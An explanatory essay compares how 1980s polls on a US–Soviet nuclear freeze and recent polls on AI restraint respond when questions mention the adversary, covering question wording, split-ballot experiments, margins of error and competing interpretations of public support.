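# How naming the Soviet Union or China changes public support for nuclear and AI restraint in polls

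## Nuclear and AI restraint in polls, and how a question brings in the adversary

Since the early 1980s, American pollsters have asked whether the country should hold back a dangerous technology when a rival state might not. In the 1980s they asked about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, and since about 2018 they have asked about artificial intelligence and China. Restraint here means a policy of limiting, slowing or pausing the development of a weapon or technology, by treaty or domestic rules. Mutual restraint, called bilateral when it involves two states, also binds the rival, while unilateral restraint means one country holds back regardless of what the rival does.

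In 1982 most Americans favoured a US–Soviet freeze on nuclear weapons, but most of that support disappeared when pollsters described a freeze that gave the Soviet Union an advantage. Researchers disagree about whether mentioning China similarly reduces support for AI restraint, and much of the disagreement is about how pollsters word the question.

### The nuclear freeze

The Nuclear Freeze campaign grew out of a proposal by Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, who wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed to deliver them. Peace groups were then promoting a moratorium by the United States alone. According to the historian Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them in December 1979 that if they made it bilateral, "the great majority of the American people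 would completely agree". In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, she likewise said the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral". The proposal therefore asked the Soviet Union to accept the same halt from the start. Forsberg's institute and three peace groups published the text in April 1980, and Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield took a version of it to Congress in March 1982. The campaign was at its height for a little over a year after that. Nearly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, voters approved the freeze in most of the places where it reached the ballot that autumn, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a heavily amended freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*. The Senate set a freeze amendment aside that October, press coverage declined after 1983, and the movement dwindled.

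President Ronald Reagan opposed a freeze because, he said at a press conference on 31 March 1982, the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority" (Reagan Library, 1982). He argued that a freeze would therefore endanger the United States and leave Moscow no incentive to negotiate reductions. He backed a rival resolution under which both sides would first cut to equal levels and only then freeze. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982), in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, traced the difference between the two resolutions to a judgement about the strategic balance. Kennedy and Hatfield's supporters saw rough parity, while their opponents saw Soviet advantages that needed correcting first. Each camp had figures to support its view, since the Soviet Union had more launchers and could lift more payload, while the United States had more warheads and more accurate land-based missiles. In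 March 1983, Reagan told a convention of evangelicals that a freeze would "reward the Soviet Union" for its military buildup and would be "virtually impossible to verify" (State Department, *Editorial Note*). Lowenthal and Freedman had partly agreed about verification: they thought monitors could follow deployment and full missile tests fairly easily, but production only with difficulty. Pollsters have since built questions around both of Reagan's claims about the adversary, that it would end up ahead and that it could cheat.

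### AI restraint and the race argument

Current polls on AI restraint cover policies of very different severity. Mandatory testing would require developers to check a system for dangers before releasing it. Slower development is vaguer, and respondents may take it to mean anything from tighter rules to a legal speed limit. A pause would stop work on the most advanced systems for a period or until developers met some condition, and a ban on superhuman AI would prohibit building systems that outperform people across the board. Pollsters can present any of these as an American law (unilateral restraint) or an international agreement (mutual restraint), and if the wording doesn't specify, many respondents will have to guess. Some of the best-known figures measure opinions about the pace of AI development, not policy. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64%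 of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. People can think the pace is too fast and still oppose every law that might change it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came closer to measuring views on policy. It found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it completely, which very few want, but that most think the United States must develop it faster than China.

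Proponents of the race argument say that those wishes conflict. They reason that AI will decide a good deal of economic and military power, and that the United States and China are competing for the lead. Safety rules slow the companies that obey them, and Chinese developers will not be obeying American rules, so restraint at home lets China gain ground. President Donald Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown on this basis, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* by the law professor Abiri (2025), a critic of the argument. Abiri rejects three assumptions he finds in it: that a lead won by speed will last, that regulation is a serious drag on innovation, and that racing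 without safeguards leaves a country safer overall. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The race argument differs from Reagan's in ways that matter for polling. Reagan warned that a freeze would lock the United States into second place, while those who make the race argument usually start from an American lead and warn of losing it. The freeze was also bilateral, whereas AI rules are often domestic, so the objection that the rival is free to carry on has more force against them.

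### How pollsters measure support

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026 and reported a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. The adults came from a panel that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits at random. The margin allows for chance in who is interviewed, and by convention it is wide enough to include the true figure in about 95 samples out of 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people who split about evenly on a question, the margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of *n*, or 2.1 for 2,140 people. AP-NORC's margin is larger mostly because pollsters add noise when they count some answers more heavily than others to make the sample match the population in traits such as age and education. CBS News interviewed 2,051 adults and reported a margin of 2.5 points.

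The difference between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, so for polls with margins of 2.9 and 2.5 points it is about 3.8 points. Two such polls could differ by three points on an identical question through sampling error alone. The margin covers only sampling error, and the question's wording, the questions before it, and the views of people who declined to take part can each shift a result by more than that.

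Most polls on restraint use the support/oppose item, in which the pollster describes a measure and asks whether the respondent is for or against it. The National Association of Evangelicals commissioned one during the freeze debate, and Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* gives the wording. The question described a "verifiable" agreement between the US and the Soviet Union to immediately stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Among evangelicals, 60% were in favour, 18% were opposed and 22% had no opinion. This question already contains adversary wording, meaning the part of a question or message about what a rival state has, will gain or will do. It presents the Soviet Union as a partner to the agreement, and the word "verifiable" reassures respondents who worry about Soviet cheating. Naming the adversary can therefore raise support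 as well as lower it, depending on how the pollster describes the adversary's conduct.

Support/oppose items have a second weakness: respondents can approve of a policy without giving anything up. Questions about priorities have the same problem. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults rated it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half gave that rating to competing with China, as Ortutay and Sanders report. Anyone could give both ratings, so the answers do not show which aim a person would give up if the two conflicted. Pollsters have two main ways of finding out. A forced choice makes people pick between stated positions, such as slowing AI down to make it safer or moving fast to stay ahead of China. A trade-off question describes a single policy and its downside, for instance by asking whether the respondent would still want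 a pause if it meant that China took the lead. Both formats measure priorities better than questions that require no sacrifice, but they depend on the pollster's account of the downside. A respondent who doubts that a pause would lose the United States its lead has no good way to say so.

Another method is to ask the same people twice. The pollster first asks about a freeze or a pause, then asks those in favour whether they would still want it if the rival did not stop, or broke the agreement. This is the most direct way to measure conditional support, meaning support that a person would withdraw if some condition failed. But if only supporters get the second question, the total can only go down, because the pollster never asks opponents whether some other condition, such as strict inspections, would change their minds. The first answer also affects the second, since some people stick with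 it to seem consistent and others take the follow-up as a hint that they missed something.

Randomised wording experiments, also called split ballots, avoid both problems. Each person in a single survey is randomly assigned one version of the question. The groups should therefore be alike apart from chance differences, so the researcher can attribute the difference in their answers to the wording. That difference is the treatment effect. The drawback is lower precision. If a survey of 2,000 people is split in half, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 4.4 points even with a simple random sample, so an experiment of ordinary size can miss a small effect.

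The experiment is worth the trouble because separate polls can easily mislead. Take two invented ones. In March, one firm asks, "Do you support or oppose slowing down the development of advanced AI?" and 68% support it. In September, another firm asks, "Should the United States slow down AI even if China moves ahead, or should it keep developing AI at the current pace?" and 45% choose to slow down. We can't attribute the whole 23-point gap to the mention of China, because other differences between the polls could have produced part of it. The firms drew different samples six months apart, and events in the news may have changed opinions in between. The first firm asked only about advanced AI, while the second asked about all AI, including the kind people use at work. The second firm also offered a respectable alternative to slowing down, and some people who support a proposal on its own will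 prefer an alternative once they see it.

Suppose a third firm asks 2,000 people the March question and adds "even if China moves ahead" for a random half of them. If 62% of those who see the plain version support slowing down, and 54% of those who see the longer one do, the clause lowered support by about eight points, and most of the original gap came from something else. The drop is an effect of the whole clause, not of naming China alone, because the firm told people as a fact that China would move ahead. Adding "if China agrees to do the same" would also have named China, but might well have raised support.

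Commentators have drawn three main conclusions from these polls and experiments. One is that support for restraint is broad but shallow, and gives way once a question names the adversary and what it stands to gain. Another is that the public does want restraint, but only if the adversary is held to it too. The third is that support for AI restraint falls somewhat when people hear the China argument, but most of it survives.

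## The view that support for restraint gives way once the adversary is named

The best evidence that public support for restraint is shallow is a New York Times/CBS News poll from the spring of 1982. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982), 72% of Americans supported freezing American and Soviet nuclear arsenals at their existing levels, but only 30% would support a freeze that allowed the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength.

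Sceptics of the freeze think the 30% is the better guide to what Americans wanted. They argue that most people liked the idea of ending the arms race but had given little thought to a freeze's possible drawbacks, and so stopped supporting it when a pollster mentioned them. The freeze's opponents also insisted that the drawbacks were real. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, said that agreeing to a freeze at that point would invite a nuclear attack. Senator Henry Jackson, who co-sponsored the rival resolution, argued that freezing first would leave Western Europe "naked" to Soviet missiles (quoted in Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*). Anyone who believed them would conclude that any freeze on offer would favour the Soviets, and that 30% was the true level of support for it.

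The 72% had also heard the Soviet Union named as the other party to the freeze, so naming the adversary evidently did not put them off. The prospect of the adversary coming out ahead did, and the sceptics' case is strongest if they limit it to that.

The same poll asked two follow-up questions about cheating. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), an MIT doctoral dissertation that reviews more than 500 surveys, dates the poll to May 1982 and gives the wording of both questions. CBS and the Times asked the 79% who favoured a freeze or had no opinion whether they would favour one if either country "could cheat on the number of its nuclear weapons without being detected". They asked the 28% who opposed a freeze or had no opinion about one in which each country could catch the other cheating. The two groups add up to 107% because people with no opinion got both questions, so the original split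 must have been 72% in favour, 21% opposed and 7% undecided.

Graham's list covers verification and includes only the two questions on cheating, so it is less certain who answered the question about a Soviet advantage. That question probably belonged to the same series. If so, and if the 30% is a share of everyone in the poll, at least 58% of the freeze's supporters (42 of 72 points) abandoned it. The share would be higher if some of the 30% had started out opposed or undecided. If the pollsters instead put the question to a separate random part of the sample, the 42-point gap would be a very large treatment effect. The archived CBS News/New York Times surveys from 1982 were telephone polls, so respondents could not have seen a follow-up coming.

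A drop of that size matters politically. Graham compared public opinion with government decisions in four arms-control efforts between 1945 and 1980, and concluded that views with less than 50% support rarely influence decision-makers, whereas support of 70% to 79% pushes the political system to act and deters opponents from fighting the decision. A senator in 1982 could have taken the same poll as a reason either to back the freeze or to ignore it.

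### Soviet advantage and cheating in other polls

Pollsters had been asking Americans about Soviet conduct since the 1940s, and sceptics can point to much evidence besides the 1982 poll. The table gives the main questions that mentioned a Soviet gain or Soviet noncompliance (breaking an agreement, openly or in secret). The May 1982 figures are from the Monitor, and Graham collected the rest.

| Date and pollster | What respondents heard | Answers |
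|---|---|---|
| April 1954, Gallup | The US and Russia cannot agree on how to inspect each other's atomic material. What should the US do? | 69% keep trying, but accept no plan without strict inspection; 13% give up |
| November 1980, Harris | Because the Russians will probably not keep their end of the bargain, "we should not sign any agreement limiting nuclear weapons" | 47% agree, 48% disagree |
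| March 1981, Roper | Agreements with the Russians are "a waste of time" because they never keep them (one of several arguments for relying on military strength) | 38% put it among the two or three most convincing |
| March 1982, Los Angeles Times | Could the Soviet Union be trusted to keep its part of a nuclear agreement? | 17% yes, 66% no |
| May 1982, CBS/New York Times | A freeze at present levels; a freeze that allows the Soviets an advantage | 72% support the first, 30% the second |
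| April 1983, Roper | An immediate freeze would lock in a Soviet lead in nuclear capability | 30% very convincing, 30% somewhat |
| April 1983, Roper | The Soviet Union cannot be trusted to live up to a freeze | 40% very convincing, 26% somewhat |
| November 1985, ABC/Washington Post | Would the Soviet Union try to cheat on a nuclear arms agreement to get an advantage? | 75% yes, 17% no |
| October 1987, Marttila & Kiley for Americans Talk Security | Because the Soviets will not keep their end of the bargain, the US should sign no agreements limiting nuclear arms | 50% agree, 45% disagree |

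Distrust of the Soviet Union was widespread and steady. In four Los Angeles Times polls between March 1982 and November 1985, 66% to 68% of respondents said the Soviets could not be trusted. NBC asked a similar question seven times from 1978 onwards, and the share ranged from 59% to 74%. Most people therefore already believed the Soviets might cheat before a pollster mentioned it, which may be why a single sentence about cheating could change so many answers.

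In Roper's 1983 poll, which used split samples, people heard and rated six arguments for an immediate freeze and six against. They were told that a convincing argument had to be both important and true. On average, 58% found the arguments against a freeze at least somewhat convincing, compared with 47% for the arguments in favour. The two highest-rated objections, at 66% each, concerned Soviet conduct: that Moscow could not be trusted to keep to a freeze, and that the US should not sign one while the Soviets were pursuing expansionist policies in places such as Afghanistan. The highest-rated argument for a freeze, at 64%, was that it would free money for spending at home. Reagan's claim that a freeze would remove the Soviets' incentive to negotiate reductions rated lowest of the six objections, at 46%. But 60% found it at least somewhat convincing that a freeze would leave the Soviets ahead,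 so a majority gave some credence to the premise of the 1982 question.

Besides distrusting the Soviets, Americans wanted to stay militarily ahead of them. *The Polls* essay *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* describes the public as "firmly committed" to American military superiority, and says that by the late 1970s people thought the US had already lost it. In an April 1986 Gallup poll, 56% wanted the US to stop nuclear tests as long as the Soviets kept up the halt they had begun the previous August, and 35% were against (Los Angeles Times' *Most Back Atom Test Ban*). The 47% who saw a loss of American nuclear strength as the greater war risk were more reluctant to stop testing than the 39% who were more worried about the arms race.

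This evidence is less direct than the 1982 CBS/Times poll. Most of these questions measured beliefs about the Soviet Union or how persuasive people found an argument, and someone can find an argument against a freeze convincing and still want a freeze. Only the CBS/Times poll reported support for a freeze both with and without a Soviet advantage, so the 42-point drop comes from a single survey.

Many people who distrusted the Soviets still didn't reject agreements altogether. About two-thirds of Americans thought the Soviets would break a nuclear agreement, but only about half were prepared to refuse all agreements for that reason, and that share barely moved between 1980 and 1987. In June 1955, NORC found that 40% of respondents wanted the US to promise not to use nuclear weapons even though they didn't think it could count on the Russians to keep agreements. Their reasons included that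 a promise was worth trying and that the US could break the agreement too if the Russians did.

Graham found opinion on arms control fairly stable over four decades, and thought ordinary people could make subtle distinctions on complex foreign policy questions, although they knew very little detail. That is compatible with the 1982 result. Many Americans wanted the arms race to stop and also wanted to stay at least level with the Soviet Union, and neither wish was weak. The plain freeze question appealed to the first wish, and the follow-up forced people to choose. If this is right, "shallow" is a slightly misleading word for the freeze sentiment, which had plenty of support but for many people ranked below staying level with the Soviet Union.

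### The Heritage Foundation's argument about the ballot

Freeze resolutions won on 25 of the 28 state and local ballots where they appeared in November 1982, by Lowenthal and Freedman's count, a result that sceptics of public support for a freeze had to explain. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation the day after the vote, argued that a ballot resolution allows only a yes or a no, with no room for qualifications. Nearly everyone, including most of those who voted no, hopes that countries will one day stop making nuclear weapons, and many voters used the resolution to express that hope. The paper also cited surveys from the previous two decades, which had consistently found Americans opposed to any agreement or unilateral step that would leave their country in "a position of relative inferiority" or rely on the Soviets to police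 themselves. It concluded that the ballots and the surveys were consistent, and that politicians would be wrong to treat the result as support for an actual treaty.

Heritage also gave the campaign some credit, saying that the freeze had efficient local organisers, a lot of publicity and few organised opponents, and that its main selling point was its simplicity. It described the public debate as mostly "an exchange of slogans", in which voters seldom got enough information to examine the proposal's assumptions.

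Heritage's point about the format is fair, but its evidence for the rest is thinner. The opening paragraphs make a claim about two decades of surveys without citing any, although Gallup's 69% for strict inspection in 1954 and the CBS/Times poll both fit it. The resolutions also didn't ask voters to accept either of the things Heritage thought they would refuse. California's called for a halt that both sides could check and verify, and New Jersey's for a "mutual, verifiable halt". A freeze supporter could reply that the Soviet-advantage question described a different proposal from the one on the ballot. Heritage's answer was that the resolutions assumed what was in dispute, since it believed that the Soviet Union already had a margin of superiority and that verifying a freeze would be very difficult or impossible. Other opponents also campaigned on the claim of Soviet superiority. In Wisconsin,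 which held its own referendum, a committee warned that a freeze would "lock the U.S. into its present position of strategic nuclear inferiority", according to a release in the Reagan Library.

Conservatives had complained about poll wording before the freeze. *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II*, an article on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, attacks a Harris survey in which Americans favoured a new SALT agreement, on limiting long-range nuclear weapons, by 75% to 12%. Harris had described the agreement as a limit on the number of warheads and missiles. The article objects that this left out the missiles' size and power, which the treaty would not limit and which favoured the Soviets. The Reagan administration then went further and claimed a national consensus that was sceptical of arms control and favoured rearmament, according to Miller's *The Freeze Debate Heats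 Up*, which also reports that the antinuclear movement had put the administration on the defensive.

Heritage's view had some support in other polls. In the survey of evangelicals that Christianity Today reported, 60% favoured a freeze agreement, yet 41% approved of Reagan's handling of the nuclear arms situation and only 26% disapproved. The general public also approved, by 43% to 34%. People who badly wanted a freeze would probably have thought less of a president who was fighting it. Some opinions on nuclear arms also changed quickly. A poll for Time in December 1982 found that 59% of registered voters thought the US had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself, down from 71% in October, a drop well outside the 4.5-point margin of error that Time gave for such comparisons. But the voters weren't simply following Reagan. Although he had just appealed for the MX missile on television, support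 for producing it was down to 35%, from 45% in September 1981.

### AI regulation and the lead over China

Advocates of the AI race argument reason about China much as the freeze's opponents reasoned about the Soviet Union. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that prompted new calls for deregulation. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article critical of the race argument, quotes David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, as saying that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". His complaint follows the same logic as the questions pollsters put to freeze supporters, which is that a rule might look sensible until people ask what the rival will do.

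Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, went further in an essay against AI safety regulation, calling Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". That ranks it above the accidents and misuse that safety rules are meant to prevent. Poll respondents who share this view have a strong reason to drop a safety rule when told that it helps China, while those who think AI itself is the greater danger may still want the rule.

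These claims are about what regulation does, but the race advocates' campaigns suggest that they also believe voters will not accept it. A website funded by Andreessen's firm urged Californians to contact their state legislators about SB 1047, a 2024 bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release, and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a policy group with funding from Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead". Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen's firm launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to back sympathetic candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

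Campaigners presumably wouldn't spend that much on advertising and elections unless they expected the China argument to work on voters. But advertisements can also give friendly legislators cover, or persuade wavering ones that a vote for regulation will hurt them politically. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She was talking about officials, and an argument can work on them without having much effect on the public.

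A sceptic about AI restraint can still use most of Heritage's argument. The 64% of Americans who tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast are expressing a worry without having to give anything up, much as voters expressed a hope in 1982. CBS News found that Americans want to slow AI and that most also want to develop it faster than China. These look like the same two wishes that the Soviet-advantage question brought into conflict. On this view, Trump can safely resist calls for a slowdown because people who now favour one will change their minds when they learn what it would mean.

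The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the rival stands to gain. In 1982 Americans had lived under Soviet missiles for decades and could easily picture and fear a Soviet advantage in nuclear strength. A Chinese lead in AI could mean better weapons, but also more popular chatbots or a larger share of the software market. Some people will hear "China takes the lead" as a threat to their lives, and others as bad news for American shareholders. If enough people hear it the second way, the China argument will reduce support for AI restraint much less than the prospect of a Soviet advantage reduced support for the freeze.

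### What the view predicts for AI polls

If AI restraint is like the freeze, majority support should become minority support when a pollster says that China would gain from it. If 58% of supporters withdrew, as in 1982, a measure with 70% support would fall to about 29%. A fall of five or ten points would show that the China argument has some force, but most measures with majority support would keep it, which would count against the view.

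If this view is right, support should also drop in experiments that randomly assign who hears about China, because the view attributes the drop to what people think of a rival's gain. If the drop appeared only when pollsters compared separate surveys, or when they asked supporters a series of discouraging follow-ups, the form of the questions would be a better explanation. Statements that China will take the lead should reduce support more than a neutral mention of China, and the 1982 poll gives no reason to expect a neutral mention to reduce it at all. American laws should lose more support than international agreements, which would bind China too.

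Predictions about agreements best distinguish this view from the idea that Americans want mutual restraint. If Americans do want mutual restraint, support should recover once China accepts the same limits. Sceptics should expect a much weaker recovery, because most Americans in the 1980s doubted that the Soviet Union would keep its word, and people who have the same doubts about China will not be reassured by its signature. Sceptics might also expect inspections to help only a little, if respondents assume that China would evade them.

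On this view, the people who abandon restraint should mostly be those who care about American superiority, as with the test ban in 1986. If support depends on people not having heard the case against restraint, it should fall in polls after opponents spend money making that case.

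## The view that the public wants restraint only if the adversary is held to it too

On this view, most Americans in 1982 wanted both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons but would have refused a freeze that left the Soviet Union ahead, and these positions are consistent. The proposed freeze was mutual and verifiable, so one with a built-in Soviet advantage was a different policy. If this view is right, the 72% figure fairly reflects opinion on the real proposal, and the 30% who accepted a Soviet advantage are a poor guide to it.

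Americans had reason to doubt Reagan's claim that the Soviets were already ahead. As The Texas Observer pointed out in May 1982, his own Defense Department's annual report for fiscal 1982 had called the two sides roughly equal in strategic nuclear power, and even Senator Jackson rejected the claim. The administration had a more specific case about Europe, where briefing slides from a White House file at the Reagan Library put the Soviet lead in intermediate-range nuclear forces at 600 to 0. A freeze would have preserved that lead. A freeze supporter who heard "Soviet advantage" could take it as supposition or as a description of Europe.

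### Stipulations and predictions

The Christian Science Monitor reported that the CBS/Times question was about a freeze that "would allow the Soviets an advantage". This wording made the Soviet advantage part of the proposal, so respondents had to accept it in order to answer. If the pollster had said that a freeze might give the Soviets an advantage, or that Reagan thought it would, respondents would have been free to doubt the prediction.

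Suppose a woman values a freeze that keeps the two sides level at plus 10, and one that puts the Soviets ahead at minus 20. She will favour a freeze as long as she thinks the chance of a Soviet advantage is below one in three. If she puts it at one in five, a freeze is worth 8 minus 4, or plus 4, and she supports it. If a pollster tells her that a freeze might help the Soviets, she could raise her estimate to one in four. The freeze is then worth 7.5 minus 5, or plus 2.5, and she still supports it. If the pollster says it would help the Soviets, the chance becomes 100%, the freeze is worth minus 20, and she opposes it, even though she values each outcome the same as before.

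The 1982 poll therefore shows that most Americans wouldn't accept a Soviet advantage, but not how many expected one. Opponents of the freeze also needed people to expect one. They had some evidence that people did, since 60% of Roper's respondents in 1983 found it at least somewhat convincing that a freeze would lock in a Soviet lead. But someone could find that argument somewhat convincing and still think there was only a one in four chance that it was right.

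### Splitting the 72%

The 1982 figures allow a rough estimate of how many people's support was conditional. If everyone who would accept a freeze under a Soviet advantage would also accept a mutual freeze that gave neither side an advantage, then the 72% who supported the mutual freeze include the 30% who supported a freeze either way. The other 42% supported it only if the Soviets gained no advantage. The remaining 28% of respondents opposed the mutual freeze or had no opinion.

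The assumption is reasonable, because it is hard to see why an American would want a freeze only if it helped Moscow. But it may not hold for every respondent. Some of the 7% who were undecided at first may have made up their minds by the later question, and other people may have misheard it or answered carelessly. A few committed disarmers might have rejected a mutual freeze as too timid but still wanted the United States to stop building weapons whatever the Soviets gained. If 5 of the 30 points came from such people, 25% supported a freeze either way and 47% conditionally. The 30% might also be a share of the freeze's supporters rather than of all respondents, in which case about 22% supported it either way and 50% conditionally. Each correction makes the conditional group larger, so 42% is a minimum, sampling error aside.

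Sceptics can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about what the 42% had in mind when they first said yes. If these respondents were already assuming that the Soviets would gain nothing, their view was settled but conditional. If they thought of the condition only when the pollster mentioned it, their first answer was as unconsidered as the sceptics think. Settling this requires polls that let people state the condition at the outset.

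### Evidence from the freeze years

Gallup asked such a question in personal interviews with 1,547 adults in late October and November 1982, and the results are in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey*. The question offered three positions on "a mutual, verifiable freeze on nuclear weapons". Over half of the public said the United States should stop building nuclear weapons if the Soviets also agreed to stop. Only minorities wanted to stop even if the Soviets did not, or to keep building whatever the Soviets did. Strong majorities also preferred a freeze "right now if the Soviets would agree" to the Reagan administration's position of freezing only after the US had built more weapons.

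This format offered the conditional position alongside an unconditional one on either side, so people could choose it without abandoning an earlier answer. The same respondents, asked how warmly they felt about 24 countries, rated the Soviet Union last, eight degrees lower than in 1978. A plurality thought the United States and the Soviet Union were about equal militarily, which may have made it easier to accept stopping where they were.

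The 1983 Gallup poll for the National Association of Evangelicals gives another estimate of the conditional group. Gallup interviewed 1,540 adults in person in mid-May, and Christianity Today reported that 75% of nonevangelicals favoured an immediate, verifiable US–Soviet freeze, with 16% opposed. Among evangelicals, who were 17% of the sample, 60% favoured it. Overall, about 72% of adults were in favour, the same as in the CBS/Times poll a year earlier. Only 22% of the general public and 15% of evangelicals supported a unilateral freeze. By the same subtraction as before, about 50% of the public and 45% of evangelicals wanted a freeze only if the Soviets froze too, or roughly seven in ten of all supporters and three in four evangelical supporters.

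Gallup's question about unilateral action contained no prediction about who would win or lose, so respondents could not have been reacting to a frightening claim in it. The group that supported a freeze only if the Soviet Union joined was still about as large. This is good evidence that many people meant "both sides" when they said yes to a freeze.

Jim Bell, the Gallup consultant who analysed the results for the association, drew a different conclusion. He pointed out that 76% of evangelicals, and a similar share of the public, did not believe the Soviets would agree to on-site inspection of their weapons. He thought people were treating the freeze question as hypothetical, with a verified freeze being wonderful but something that "realistically" "can't be expected". He also noted that more than half of evangelicals saw American nuclear inferiority as the bigger risk of war, while only 19%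 chose the continuing arms build-up. Bell may not have been neutral. A James S. Bell Jr., former director of the Gallup Religion Poll, appears on the title page of the Counter Freeze Committee's paper *Nuclear Freeze Lobby Scandal* (March 1983), and he is probably the same man. His point about inspection still needs an answer, because it rests on Gallup's figures.

People who distrusted the Soviets could still want an agreement with them if they thought a nuclear war would kill them. Daniel Yankelovich, a pollster, and John Doble reviewed the surveys in *Public mood* (1984) and concluded that Americans now thought their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange. Most opposed communism, but they no longer saw the Soviets in black and white and didn't want to be assertive in dealing with them. Yankelovich and Doble called these opinions contradictory and took them as a sign that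 the public was pragmatic and ready for more far-reaching arms control. In a Los Angeles Times poll (1985), 81% believed that neither side would win a nuclear war, and 63% thought the United States had to "live and let live" with the Soviets.

Distrust did affect who joined the majority. Psychologists who studied Americans in the mid-1980s found that those who did not support a nuclear moratorium were considerably more hostile to the Soviet Union than supporters, and readier to defer to experts. In 1988, Yankelovich worked on a larger study that combined polls with a month of public forums in four cities. He said that Americans did "not want instant detente". They wanted to proceed cautiously, stay militarily strong and guard against Soviet manipulation (the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation*). These views are compatible with support for a mutual freeze, but they suggest that people expected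 a mutual freeze to come with strong guarantees.

### American leadership and multinational oversight of AI

People who want the United States to lead in AI can also want other countries involved in overseeing it. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, the research organisation where they work. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at six or higher, and 72% rated their concern about China becoming the leader at six or higher. A larger share, 78%, rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems at six or higher, and 48% rated it ten.

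The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above", which the researchers treat as giving no opinion. More than half of those who chose another option picked the multinational or the public-private partnership. Americans had also endorsed both racing and cooperating in a 2018 survey experiment.

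Sargent and his co-authors also estimated how each attitude was related to the choice, holding constant the other attitudes, age, income and sex. The table gives their estimates as odds ratios. A figure of 1.23 means that each extra point on the ten-point scale multiplies a person's odds of choosing that option over "none of the above" by 1.23.

| Each extra point of | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | Private firms | US government |
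|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring AI | 1.23 | 1.02 (not significant) | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Importance of US leadership | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| Concern about Chinese leadership | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.04 (not significant) | 1.11 | 1.14 |

People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, but they were also more likely to choose every other kind of manager, probably in part because they had firmer opinions. People more concerned about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but concern about China had no clear relationship with choosing a multinational partnership.

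This is suggestive evidence about restraint at best. Sargent and colleagues asked who should run advanced AI, and someone could trust a multinational partnership to run it at full speed. The partnership also would not have to include China. A respondent might have pictured the United States working with Britain and Japan to stay ahead of Beijing. The survey shows that people can want both to lead and to share control, but the researchers did not ask whether people would accept limits on American AI if China accepted them too.

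### The objection that the rival will cheat

If people support restraint only when the rival is bound by it, opponents can always argue that the rival will break its word. Most Americans in the 1980s already believed this about the Soviets. Bell's figures make the problem look worse. Suppose that only the 24% or so who did not rule out Soviet inspections thought a mutual freeze was possible, and that they were spread evenly among supporters and opponents. Support for a freeze in practice would then come from the 22% who wanted one unilaterally and about 24% of the 50% who wanted a mutual one, or 34% of the public in all. That is close to the 30% estimate that sceptics of the freeze have always preferred.

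Opponents of restraint may not need strong evidence to persuade people. In the poll that Time commissioned after the November 1982 ballots, 39% of Americans agreed with Reagan that foreign Communists had "duped" the leaders of the freeze movement, a claim the magazine described as totally unsupported.

But doubting that Moscow would let inspectors in is different from doubting that it would keep an agreement. Someone who expected Moscow to refuse inspection could still favour offering a verifiable freeze, because a refusal would mean no agreement and the United States would have given up nothing. The 34% calculation wrongly counts everyone who expected a refusal as an opponent of the offer. Doubt that the Soviets would comply is more serious, since they could sign a freeze and secretly break it, which could leave the United States behind. Experts also disagreed about that danger. Steven Baker,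 an arms-control specialist at the University of Texas, told The Texas Observer that hidden warhead production could be a huge loophole. Analysts working with the campaign replied that a freeze would shut whole weapons plants, which would be easier to monitor than limits on their output.

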